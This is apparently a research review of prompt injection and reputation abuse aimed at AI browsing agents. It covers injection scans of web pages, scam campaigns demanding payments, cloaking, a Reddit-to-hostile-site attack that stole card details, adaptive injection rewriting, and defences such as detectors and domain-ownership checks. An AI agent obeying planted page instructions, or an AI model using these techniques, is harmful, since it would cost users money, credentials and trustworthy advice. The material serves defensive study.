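"Operator" here means whoever controlled the site's own content, whether an original owner, a recent buyer of the domain, or possibly a hacker with access to the site's files. The study doesn't report whether any of the domains had changed hands, so it can't show whether bought domains carry more hostile instructions than others. Recent buyers probably wrote only a minority of these instructions, though, because 66% of the pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier already contained an injection then.

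More than half of the operators' instances were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. Khodayari and colleagues counted every header that matched one of their phrases as an injection. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a study for the security company Signals Corps, Andrews (2026) scanned the headers of 217 million web responses and found 7,959 sites sending text aimed at AI agents, but classed only 30 of them as injection attempts. Most messages to agents are therefore not attacks, and the total depends heavily on what a researcher counts as an injection.

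### Pranks, protests and attacks

Many of the instructions Khodayari and colleagues found would do a user little harm even if an agent obeyed them. The most common one is a request for random numbers. The table covers all 15,387 instances. Its rows add up to more than that because an instruction can have several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by demanding nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
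| Protecting copyright or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the AI's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The 1,521 promotional instances are the closest to what a buyer of an old domain might want. One host supplied 541 of them, with text telling AI systems to treat each page as the authoritative source on its subject and to trust no other. The false reviews in SearchGEO relied instead on looking credible to gain an agent's trust.

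Some of these instructions are clearly jokes. One article about accessibility settings has a hidden instruction for AI readers to print the word "cabbage" five million times. An author can be a reliable source on accessibility and still plant a prank for chatbots, so knowing who runs a site isn't enough to tell whether its pages contain such instructions.

Google also scanned Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that most of the prompt injections it found were pranks, attempts to deter AI visitors, guidance for AI summaries or efforts to promote a business. It found few attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a website author's experiment. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

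Both scans began with a search for known phrases, so they can miss an instruction in new wording. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their instances try to override the AI's existing task, but their search favored such instances because many of its phrases were commands to do that. An attacker who politely describes a payment as a normal part of installing software may use none of these phrases. The researchers say they could also have missed instructions in other languages, in images and on pages that require a login, and they call their count a lower bound.

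### Whether popular sites are safer

Khodayari and colleagues compared injection rates across domains by popularity, using the February 2026 Tranco ranking. Rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular domains, whatever their subject. They rose sharply beyond rank 100,000, with a clear concentration between ranks 100,000 and one million.

Popularity is therefore some evidence that a page is free of such text. But rates were high even for some popular domains in certain categories, including job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone companies. The researchers suggest that people target these sites for economic reasons. Job boards, shops and hosting companies probably also have high rates because they publish a lot of text written by other people. Banks and airlines, which publish little of it, had lower rates.

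The result is also less reassuring for an agent that relies on a site's age or inbound links, because a former charity or local news site could easily rank between 100,000 and one million, where these instructions are more common.

### How often models obey

To test whether the instructions work, the researchers chose 100 different ones and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, making 5,200 trials.

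| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure after loading | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The smallest models, with up to 8 billion parameters, did worst, following 8.0% of the plain-text instructions. Larger and closed-source models followed between 2.4% and 3.4% of them. Across all formats, the two closed-source models, including GPT-5.4, followed the instructions in only five of 800 trials.

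Page structure probably helps because it contains clues that text is hidden. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes how conversion to plain text removes those clues. Saxton made a fake council page about bin collections and planted six instructions in it, including one in white text on a white background. Two of them, in a code comment and an image description, disappeared in the conversion. The other four remained, with nothing to distinguish them from the page's real content. A person viewing the page would have read that the service cost £52, but a model given the converted text would also have received an instruction to say it was free.

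Some of the low rates for structured pages are misleading because HTML code and full responses were often too long for a model to process, and a model that fails before it answers hasn't shown that it can resist an attack. The snapshots are a fairer comparison, since they rarely caused errors and still had a much lower rate than plain text.

The plain-text figure of 3.9% may be too low. Headers are not part of a page's text, so any instruction that was only in a header couldn't have reached the model in that format. Khodayari and colleagues don't say how many of the 100 this affected, but the rate among instructions that did reach the model could have been higher.

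In six trials, a model pointed out the prompt injection but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These results fit SearchGEO's, where hidden commands almost never worked. They also suggest that chance encounters with this kind of text pose little danger. An agent that read a million random pages as plain text would find about eight with injections and, at a compliance rate of 3.9%, would probably obey none of them. However, the models in these trials only wrote summaries and had no tools, so the results can't show how often an agent would make a payment or run a program. An attacker can also place a link where agents already look, rather than wait for chance visits.

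### From a trusted platform to a hostile site

In February 2025, Li, Zhou and colleagues at Columbia University and the University of Maryland gave an early demonstration of this in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*. They attacked two commercial agents that could operate a web browser, MultiOn and Anthropic's Computer Use.

In one attack, the researchers invented a German refrigerator, built a website for it on a domain they registered, and posted about it on Reddit. When an agent looking for the refrigerator opened one of the posts, it found an instruction to complete the user's request on the linked website. That site had a form asking for credit card details, which the researchers had given the agent beforehand. Other attacks used a fake program for private browsing and an email asking the user's family for money.

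MultiOn went offline before the researchers began recording success rates, so the counts are for Anthropic's agent.

| Where the agent started | What the attacker wanted | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit post | Credit card number and address | 10 of 10 |
| Hostile website, opened directly | Credit card number and address | 0 of 10 |
| Reddit post | To download and run an unknown program | 10 of 10 |
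| Reddit post | To send a scam email from the user's account | 10 of 10 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the attack works because agents trust established platforms. The attack succeeded ten times through Reddit and never in the direct test, but the two tests differed in more than the platform. The Reddit post contained an instruction to visit the site and finish the task there, while in the direct test the agent apparently got only the link. The instruction could explain the different results, with Reddit's reputation adding little. Showing the agent the same post on an unknown forum would have helped show whether Reddit's reputation mattered.

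The counts also don't show how often an agent would find such a Reddit post by itself, because each trial began with the agent already on the post. The researchers chose an obscure product partly to keep real users from finding the posts. A real attacker could target popular searches but would face much more competition there.

Still, the attack shows that an attacker needs little control over a reputable site. The researchers opened Reddit accounts and wrote posts, without buying or hacking the site. The simplest posts, with no pictures and hardly any explanation, worked best. The hostile page was on the researchers' own new domain, so a check of Reddit's age or ownership would have found nothing wrong.

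Agents have changed a great deal since then, so ten out of ten is not a sensible estimate for current ones. Crude instructions usually failed in SearchGEO and in the test of 5,200 summaries, but neither test reproduced this attack or gave models a stored credit card. Google writes of its own products that engineers can't solve indirect prompt injection once and then stop working on it. Following a reputable site to an unknown source also remains a risk, since coding agents installed unclaimed packages named in companies' llms.txt files.

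### Attack campaigns without confirmed victims

Security companies have found hostile pages that go well beyond jokes. Zscaler's 2026 report *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. In the first, a website posed as the documentation for a Python library. Hidden text told agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error and gave them a way to pay. The attacker repeated the claim in the structured data that describes the page to search engines, and filled the page with keywords so that it would rank in searches for the library.

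The attacker also had ten repositories on GitHub, each linking to a similar website. Li and colleagues used Reddit in a similar way, linking from a well-known platform to a domain with no reputation of its own. Several of the domain names in the attacker's campaign sound respectable, like those of a runners' blog or a transport authority. Zscaler doesn't suggest that any of the domains had an earlier owner, so the campaign is evidence of attackers using descriptive names and a trusted platform, not inherited reputation.

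Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could browse and make payments, with no spending limit and no real money. Four of 26 models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler calls the results evidence of "real-world impact", but the payments took place in its own test system.

The evidence for victims is weak. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small sum the page requested. Zscaler thinks the money may have come from earlier attacks. The website also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a matching payment wouldn't prove that an agent made it. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report doesn't show any.

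The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments. Its hidden text told models to rank the fake site first and call it the official one. Zscaler asked the same number of models which sites were trustworthy:

| What the model saw | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the official site | None |
| The fake site and other web pages, but not the official site | GPT-5.4 |
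| Only the fake site | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing the genuine site helps a model recognise an imitation. This would help less against someone who had bought the genuine domain, because there would be no other official site to compare it with.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, presents 12 cases from web traffic the company monitors. One page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and fake customer comments. It contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve the page. Other pages tried to make agents send $5,000, subscribe to a paid service or write only positive reviews of a spa.

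Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an AI ad checker in actual use. It reports no successful attack on an agent in the other cases either, and rates their severity by the attacker's apparent intent. A hidden instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical, even if no agent would obey it.

The company also reports that attackers sought irrelevant output in 28.6% of the cases in its data, tried to destroy data in 14.2%, and tried to get past content checks in 9.5%. It doesn't give the total number of cases, so these shares can't show how common attacks are. The two reports also partly overlap. The runners' blog on Zscaler's list is one of Unit 42's 12 cases, listed there as a page that tries to make agents buy shoes.

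Together, the reports show that people are publishing pages designed to make agents spend money, and that some models would comply if they were able to pay. They don't show that any agent's user has lost money this way, but victims might not notice a charge of a few dollars. Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept the price low for that reason.

### Pages that only agents see

Anyone who opens a suspicious page can in principle find hidden text by examining its code. Cloaking prevents this because the server sends the hostile version only to agents. The server can recognise agents by the name they send, their network address, technical traits of their browsing software or their behaviour.

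In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) tested the idea on a private website that offered software documentation. The site showed people the documentation but showed agents a demand to identify themselves using a secret key stored on the user's computer. The attack worked on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all running in the coding tool Cursor. Zychlinski doesn't report the number of attempts, and all three models are now old.

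Cloaking would be useful to someone who buys a lapsed domain. If the domain had belonged to a charity, the buyer could restore the charity's pages for human visitors and search engines but show agents different content. An investigator who compared the site with its archived copies would find no change.

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, looked for this on popular sites in October 2026. Their software opened each page several times within a minute or two, both as an ordinary Chrome browser and under the names of AI agents and other bots. Many pages change between visits, so the researchers used the repeated Chrome visits to measure ordinary variation. Without this correction, they would have flagged 7.2% of sites for differences between two visits by the same browser.

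On 4,705 popular sites, a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User got the same page as Chrome 74% of the time, a refusal 21% and a different page 5%. An unknown bot also got a different page on 2.9% of sites, so most of the differences were not specific to AI.

Only four sites added text that was addressed to AI systems and not sent to browsers. Three of them offered help with reading technical documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave AI visitors a version of its page that included a bank's sponsored text. Chen, Chen and Karray don't name the publisher, but they cite an earlier report of the same practice at *Time*. Google's search crawler received the page without the sponsored text, so a page's search rank can be based on a different version from the one agents read.

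This suggests that cloaking against agents is rare on popular sites, but the test could have missed the most careful attackers. The researchers could copy an agent's name but not its network address, so a site that cloaked only for genuine agents would have shown them the harmless version. They also focused on the 10,000 most popular domains and took a smaller sample of less popular ones. The scans by Khodayari and colleagues and by Google could also have missed hostile sites, because such a site can recognise Common Crawl's crawler and send it a clean page.

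The refusals may matter more in everyday use than the altered pages, because when honest sites refuse agents, as with publishers' blocks on Gemini, hostile sites make up a larger share of what agents can read. Genuine agents probably meet fewer refusals than the researchers' imitation did, since Anthropic's own page-fetching tool could open 77% of a sample of pages that had refused the imitation.

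Most text for agents is in plain view. Of the 77 sites where the researchers found typical phrases addressed to AI systems, 76 showed the same text to browsers. About 70 sites used their llms.txt files to tell models how to describe the company, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources or which products to recommend. In a test on six open-weight models, adding such an instruction raised the share of answers that followed it by about seven percentage points. Warning the models in the prompt that web content was untrusted had almost no effect on that increase.

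## Defences, and the evidence for each

A hostile page has to appear in the search results, pass any check on its domain and get its text into the agent's context window before it can change what the agent says or does. Search engines and developers can try to stop it at each step. Most of their defences work mainly against one of two harms, either the agent obeying the page's instructions or the agent believing its false claims.

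| Defence | Where it acts | Against obeying a page | Against believing a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam rules | Search engine | Help if they remove the page | Help if they remove the page |
| Ownership-continuity check | Domain | Little help | Removes trust that a new owner didn't earn |
| Age thresholds, blocklists, allowlists | Domain | Keep out some hostile sites | Keep out some hostile sites |
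| Injection detector | Page | Catches many instructions | No help, because a false review contains no instruction |
| Limits on actions, user approval | Agent | Limit the damage | May stop a bad purchase, but not bad advice |
| Source-independence check | Agent | No help | Exposes some synthetic consensus |

### Search engines' spam rules

Google prohibits expired domain abuse, which its *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines as buying an expired domain and reusing it mainly to manipulate rankings, with content of little or no value. Its example is a former medical site that now hosts casino content. The same announcement introduced a rule against site reputation abuse, in which a trusted site hosts outsiders' pages, such as a rented casino section, so that they rank better. Sites that break either rule can rank lower in the results or disappear from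 them. Both rules allow a buyer to use an old domain for an original and useful site.

Under the current rules, Google generally assumes that a page, even a new one, matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. That is reasonable while one party runs the site. After a sale, however, the new owner's first article benefits from the previous owner's work until Google notices the change.

Google did notice what happened to The Hairpin, a women-run website that closed in 2018. Its domain expired in 2023, and a Serbian DJ bought it and filled it with AI-generated articles. According to Search Engine Journal, he told *Wired* that he had bought the domain for its authority and reputation. Google had dropped the site from its index by March 2024. But this was an unusually easy case, since the buyer had admitted his purpose to a magazine, and the site had probably been running for months by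 then.

Other converted domains lasted longer. ChatGPT was citing the arts charity's old domain as a source on casinos in July 2025, 16 months after Google announced the rule. Either Google had missed the site, or ChatGPT found it through another index, where Google's rules don't apply.

As worded, Google's rules on expired domains and third-party content don't clearly cover cases where a company such as Clickout buys a working news site, because the domain hasn't expired and the new owner's articles aren't third-party content. Google can still use its rule against mass-produced pages, and it reserves the right to act against any kind of spam it detects. Its rules now ban attempts to manipulate the AI answers in Google Search, a change that Search Engine Roundtable's *June 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) lists among the previous month's news.

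### Publishers' objections and the European inquiry

Google's rule on site reputation abuse met much more resistance than its rule on expired domains. Google widened the site reputation rule in November 2024 and was apparently enforcing it in Germany by January 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) describes a search for discount codes that had previously returned many news websites but no longer showed third-party content near the top.

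Publishers replied that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are a normal part of their income. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that a single manual penalty could remove such a section from search almost overnight.

The European Commission opened an inquiry into Google's anti-spam policy under the Digital Markets Act on 13 November 2025, according to CDE Almería's *EU investigates Google for possible DMA breach in demoting media content*. The Act is an EU law that governs the largest technology platforms and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025) reports the Commission's concern that the policy interfered with a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money.

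In a partial concession, Google stopped applying manual penalties under this rule to results for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) on 30 August 2026. Instead, it may separate the section from the rest of the site so that, over time, the section ranks independently, according to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Penalties still affect results for users elsewhere, so the same page can rank differently in Germany and the United States.

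A Commission spokesman welcomed the change and said the Commission would monitor how Google applies it, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), a Reuters story. The Commission doesn't appear to have formally closed the inquiry. The €890 million in fines it announced in July 2026 were for other practices (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

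The European version of Google's site reputation policy may be the better remedy for borrowed reputation. *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) compares it to withdrawing a subsidy, because the section loses the host's help but suffers no further penalty. Google can therefore stop a casino page from benefiting from a newspaper's reputation without punishing a useful coupon page.

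Separating a rented section from the main site is a slow defence. Google says that separation isn't automatic and that a separated section doesn't lose the main site's ranking signals at once. A casino that rents a section for three months could therefore earn most of its money before the change takes effect. The European exception covers only the site reputation policy, so Google can still penalise a converted charity domain everywhere, including in Europe.

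When Google's reviewers assess a section, they consider whether its design and quality match the rest of the site, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. In one of Google's examples, a business publication hosts an article promoting CBD oil. The article names no author, isn't linked from the site's main sections, and has text that also appears on an online marketplace. An agent could check all of this before treating a page as the host's own work.

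### An algorithm for ownership continuity

An ownership continuity check estimates when the current owner took over a domain and ignores any reputation from before then. The version below uses four events as possible signs of a new owner: a reset registration date, a new registrar, new name servers (the machines that tell browsers where to find a site) and a new topic. The 90-day window is arbitrary, and a developer would have to test it.

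1. Read the creation date in the current registration record.
2. Find the earliest known use of the name, such as the first archived page or an older registration record.
3. If the earliest use came before the creation date, record a date reset on the creation date.
4. Search the domain's history for changes of registrar, name servers and topic, and record when each happened.
5. Find the latest 90-day period that contains at least two of the four events, one of which must be a date reset or a change of topic.
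6. If there is such a period, start the domain's reputation at the first event in it. Ignore links, citations and popularity from before then.
7. If there is no such period and the history is complete, keep the whole reputation. If records are missing, report that continuity is unknown.

Step 5 requires a date reset or a new topic because an honest owner who moves to another provider may change the registrar and name servers together. A date reset alone isn't enough either, because some owners forget to renew their domain and then register it again.

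The table applies the check to two invented charity domains that now promote casinos.

| | Lapsed and re-registered | Sold at auction before deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest archived page | June 2009 | June 2009 |
| Creation date | 3 March 2026 | 12 May 2009 |
| New registrar | 3 March 2026 | None |
| New name servers | 4 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 |
| First casino pages | 10 March 2026 | 20 March 2026 |
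| Result of the date test alone | Changed hands | No change found |
| Result of the full check | Reputation starts 3 March 2026 | Reputation starts 5 March 2026 |

The date test misses the auctioned domain, but the full check catches it because the name servers and topic changed within 15 days of each other. Most of Sable Squirrel's traceable purchases would probably look similar, since 94% of them went live within two weeks.

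A patient buyer can avoid the check. If the casino pages had appeared in July, the name servers would have been the only change in the 90-day period, and the domain would have kept its reputation. Clickout's gradual conversions could go undetected in the same way. The Hairpin's buyer kept some of the original articles, which would make a change of topic harder to detect. With cloaking, a buyer could show the checker a restored copy of the old site.

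The check also penalises some honest owners. A charity that merges with another, changes its focus and moves its website would lose its earlier reputation. The harm is moderate if the agent then treats the site as new instead of blocking it. An honest buyer who starts a blog on an old name would be in the same position as someone who registered a new name.

Infoblox and EchoLoc already compare old and new registration records, but nobody appears to have tested whether the full check improves an agent's answers. Search engines are in the best position to run the check, because an agent that runs it after searching can distrust a bought site but can't recover the honest pages that the site pushed out of the results.

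### Age thresholds, blocklists and allowlists

An age threshold is simpler, since the agent only has to reject domains younger than, say, 90 days. It would have stopped Unit 42's fake postal shop, but it also rejects legitimate new sites. An attacker can get past it by leaving a domain idle until it is old enough, as Interisle notes some criminals do. Measuring age from the last change of ownership, as the continuity check does, would at least extend the rule to auctioned domains.

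Blocklists rarely flag established sites by mistake, but they are incomplete. EchoLoc's classifier found thousands of malicious re-registered domains missing from Infoblox's threat data. Blocklists also tend to cover malware and fraud, so a site that publishes dishonest software reviews may never appear on one.

An allowlist gives the tightest control over what an agent reads, if the software enforces it. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, found a way to bypass the domain check in Browser Use, a popular open-source agent. Software updates can fix that kind of flaw, but not the more basic problem that an allowlist approves a domain name no matter who owns it.

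Developers could reduce that problem with little effort by saving each domain's creation date, registrar and name servers when they approve it. If any of these changed, the software would suspend the domain until someone reviewed it. This is easier than reconstructing years of history, and OpenAI's limit of 100 entries keeps the number of reviews small. This check would still miss rented sections, hacked pages and sales in which the buyer kept the same registrar and name servers.

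### Detectors that look for instructions

An injection detector reads a page before the agent does and flags text that seems to give the agent orders. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) at Perplexity, the AI search company that makes the browser agent Comet, built a test of such detectors. They put text from real websites into realistic page code and added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields. They planted instructions in some of the pages, varying the type of attack, its position and its wording.

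The table shows average balanced accuracy for more than 20 detection models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of clean pages passed. Random guessing would score 50%.

| What varied | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Direct command, 84.6% | Disguised as ordinary text, 75.3% |
| Position | Hidden in a data attribute, 91.6% | Written into a visible paragraph, 74.0% |
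| Type of attack | Asking for the agent's own instructions, 85.0% | In a language other than English, 76.0% |
| Harmless lookalikes on the page | None, 90.5% | Three, 81.3% |

Detectors were therefore weakest against instructions that read like normal content, which are also the easiest for a site's owner to write. The drop caused by lookalikes is somewhat uncertain because only 44 pages had no lookalikes.

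Perplexity also trained its own detector, BrowseSafe. Its dataset page, *BrowseSafe-Bench*, reports a precision of 0.978, a recall of 0.841 and an F1 score of 0.904, compared with at most 0.863 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The recall means that the detector caught 84% of attacks, which is lower than the 91% detection rate that Perplexity gives and The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* repeats.

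*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), also from Perplexity, presents a larger test with 38,675 pairs of pages. The two pages in each pair differ only in whether they contain an injection, so a detector can't do well by learning that attacks tend to appear on a certain kind of site. Most of the injections came from pages that Perplexity's browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026.

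The next table compares some of the detectors. BrowseSafe-Guard is a small model that the researchers trained on other pairs from the same collection. Markdown is a plain-text format that keeps headings and links. The shares of attacks caught are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

| Detector | Attacks caught in HTML | False alarms in HTML | Attacks caught in Markdown | False alarms in Markdown |
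|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 94% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 97% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 77% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% | 16% | 6.5% |

False alarms matter a lot because an agent reads many clean pages. If it read ten clean pages for one question and the errors were independent, GPT-6 Astra would wrongly flag at least one 79% of the time, and BrowseSafe-Guard working on HTML would do so 13% of the time. If the agent discarded every flagged page, the user would then lose many good sources. BrowseSafe-Guard, the small detector, is also cheap enough to check every page, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, while the frontier models cost between $19 and $181.

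A false-alarm rate of 1.4% is high because hostile instructions are so rare on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight pages per million. At a 1.4% false-alarm rate, a detector that scanned a million pages would raise roughly 13,500 false alarms to catch those eight. Perplexity's production data also suggest that most alarms are false. The researchers started with about 603,000 pages that the company's classifier had flagged, plus others that matched suspicious phrases. Three other models cast a total of six votes on each page, and the researchers kept the 58,036 pages with at least four votes for a real injection. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those pages, the other models would have confirmed only about a tenth of its alarms.

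The scores probably overstate how well the detectors work. The test excluded any attack that none of the voting models recognised, and BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage over general models because it had been trained on similar pages. Attackers also keep changing their methods. Chen, Zhang and colleagues counted 481 combinations of attack type, position and goal by the end of 2025, and 614 by September 2026.

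### Treating page text as data

The next defence is to train or instruct the agent to treat everything on a page as information, never as orders. This rule should apply to every site, because a good reputation doesn't give a page authority over the agent.

A model can recognise an injected instruction as an attack and still follow it. In *BrowseSafe++*, 15 models classified pages in one test and carried out users' tasks on the same pages in another. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page as an attack in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged the page and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0%. Developers therefore can't rely on the agent's ability to spot attacks, and the software has to remove the flagged text or stop the task.

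The researchers also tested attackers who learn from failure. They first ran 1,024 tasks in a closed test system with the original injection. When an attack failed, one model analysed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all. The table shows the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded. The last two columns separate attacks that changed only the agent's answer from those that made it take an action, such as altering a file or sending a message.

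| Agent | Original text | After revision | Revised, changing the answer | Revised, causing an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Claude Sonnet 5's 2.1% is lower than the 19.7% in the earlier test, probably because the earlier test counted any sign of following the injection, while this one required the agent to complete the attacker's goal.

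The first column matches the low success rates of crude instructions elsewhere, but the second shows that those low rates are not very reassuring. Someone who owns a domain can edit a page as often as they like and test each version on their own copy of the agent, while someone who posts one comment on another person's site has fewer chances. Ownership therefore gives an attacker an advantage even if the domain's reputation has no effect.

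People may devise worse attacks than these automated ones. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. Anthropic uses both people and classifiers to protect its browser agent. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, it described the model as a major improvement but said prompt injection was far from solved.

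### Limiting what the agent can do

The agent's software can limit the harm caused by malicious instructions that get past detection. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection lowers the chance of an attack but doesn't remove the danger, and that even a small failure rate is unacceptable when an agent can use someone's email or bank account. It cites a demonstration against Comet by the browser company Brave, in which a user asked for a summary of a page and hidden text made the agent fetch one-time passwords from the user's email. Summarising a page doesn't require access to email, and without that access the agent couldn't have fetched the passwords.

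One way to build in such limits, which Mudryi and colleagues recommend, is to separate planning from reading. A planner sees only the user's request and decides on the steps, such as opening five reviews of accounting software and returning each product's name and price. A second model reads the pages and fills in the answers but can't add a step. A hostile page could make it return the wrong product but couldn't make it send an email. The separation works best when the steps are predictable, but in many browsing tasks they aren't, because the agent has to read one page before it knows which to open next.

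Another approach hides private data from the model. Browser Use can replace a password with a placeholder, which the software swaps for the real password when the agent fills in a form. The model never sees the password, but it still chooses which form to fill in, so a hijacked agent could enter the placeholder on an attacker's page and the software would insert the real password. Tying each password to one domain would prevent that, unless the domain had a new owner.

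The agent can ask the user before making a payment or installing anything. Soroko (2026), in *The Agentic Trap*, considers this friction necessary but gives no figures on how often people catch a bad request. Users may approve too quickly if an agent asks often, and the $3 licence fee in Zscaler's case would look harmless to many. An old domain also makes the request more convincing, because the user sees a name they recognise. The approval screen could help by showing the amount, the recipient and any recent change in the site's ownership.

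These limits do not correct an agent's false beliefs. An agent with no access to money or email can still advise a charity to buy bad accounting software, and the charity may buy it without the agent's help.

### Checking that sources are independent

An agent can guard against believing a false page by checking whether several sources agree, but real agreement is hard to tell from synthetic consensus. SearchGEO's defence prompt told agents to find independent sources without telling them how to test independence, and it had limited success against synthetic consensus. Fine-tuning against repetition made a small model less easily swayed by copies, but it doesn't show who controls them.

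A better check would group sources before counting them. Suppose five pages recommend the same accounting program. Two are on domains registered on the same day with the same registrar, a third repeats their wording, and a fourth cites the third as its only evidence. The agent should count those four as one source, which leaves two sources instead of five. It could then look for a first-hand test of the program, or tell the user how weak the evidence is.

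Each of these clues is weak on its own. Thousands of unrelated sites use the same large hosting companies, honest news sites republish the same agency reports, and registration records often hide the owner. An agent that treated every shared detail as proof of common control would reject many legitimate sources.

Bought domains make the independence check even harder. Five new domains from one buyer may have similar creation dates and the same registrar, but five old ones can differ in creation date, registrar, subject and inbound links because their previous owners were independent of each other. The agent would have to notice that all five had changed owners recently, so the independence check depends on the continuity check.

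## How to test a rule for trusting websites

Nobody appears to have measured how much an AI agent trusts a domain's buyer because of the domain's past reputation, or whether checking if the domain has changed hands would reduce that trust. The test proposed here borrows methods from earlier studies and tries to fill the gaps they left.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) came closest. A data void is a subject with little or no content on the web. The researchers invented 56 claims about such subjects, for example that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red, and published one page on each claim. They then asked three AI products about the claims. The table shows how often an answer cited the page, used its content or listed its address.

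| Where the page was | Pages | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain over six years old, with inbound links | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google by hand | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New site, not submitted | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the three products, pages on the old domain succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 29% for submitted pages on new sites. But Guerra and colleagues point out that age, links, hosting and indexing varied together, so the gap doesn't show what age or links contributed. Indexing alone may matter a great deal, since both groups of new sites used GitHub's free hosting and only the submitted pages appeared. The gap may also partly reflect the claims themselves, since each was placed on only one kind of site and some were much easier to spread than others. The study didn't vary who owned the old domain.

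### Crossing history, truth and instructions

The proposed test uses three domain histories: a new domain, an old one with its original owner, and an old one with a new owner. For each history, the page's main claim is either true or false, which gives six cases.

| Domain's history | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| New | Honest newcomer | Cheap attack |
| Old, same owner | Established site that is right | Established site that is wrong |
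| Old, new owner | Honest buyer | Bought reputation |

The test runs each case with and without a planted instruction, making 12 conditions. It runs every question in all 12, so a question that is easy to attack affects each condition equally.

Researchers have to keep the page's text the same while varying whether it is true, which they can do by changing the other search results. Suppose the page says that an invented accounting program can file a charity's annual return. The other results and the reference answer would confirm this in half of the runs and contradict it in the rest. Both answers should be equally plausible, as in *Whose Facts Win?*, so that the model can't reject one as absurd.

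The planted instruction is one extra sentence telling the agent to open a harmless test address, and a log records whether the agent opens it. If a site's history affects how often agents believe its pages but not how often they obey instructions planted there, a reputation rule will do little to protect against prompt injection.

The test also keeps the false page's search rank fixed. Shah and Ozgur did this by letting their search software rank the ordinary pages and then inserting the false page at a set position. They removed it after each run so that it couldn't affect the next.

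Two differences in attack success rate on the false claims give the main result:

original owner's advantage = rate for old domain, same owner − rate for new domain

buyer's advantage = rate for old domain, new owner − rate for new domain

If the false claim succeeded 20% of the time on a new domain, 35% on an old one with the same owner and 33% on an old one with a new owner, the original owner would have an advantage of 15 percentage points over the new domain and the buyer would have 13, so the agent would be extending nearly all of the old reputation to the buyer. If a continuity check cut the buyer's success rate to 22%, the buyer's advantage would fall to two points.

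The researchers should run the conditions three times: with no ownership records, with a lookup tool that the agent may use, and with software that enforces the rule. If an agent does well only in the third run, users can't rely on it to use the records by itself.

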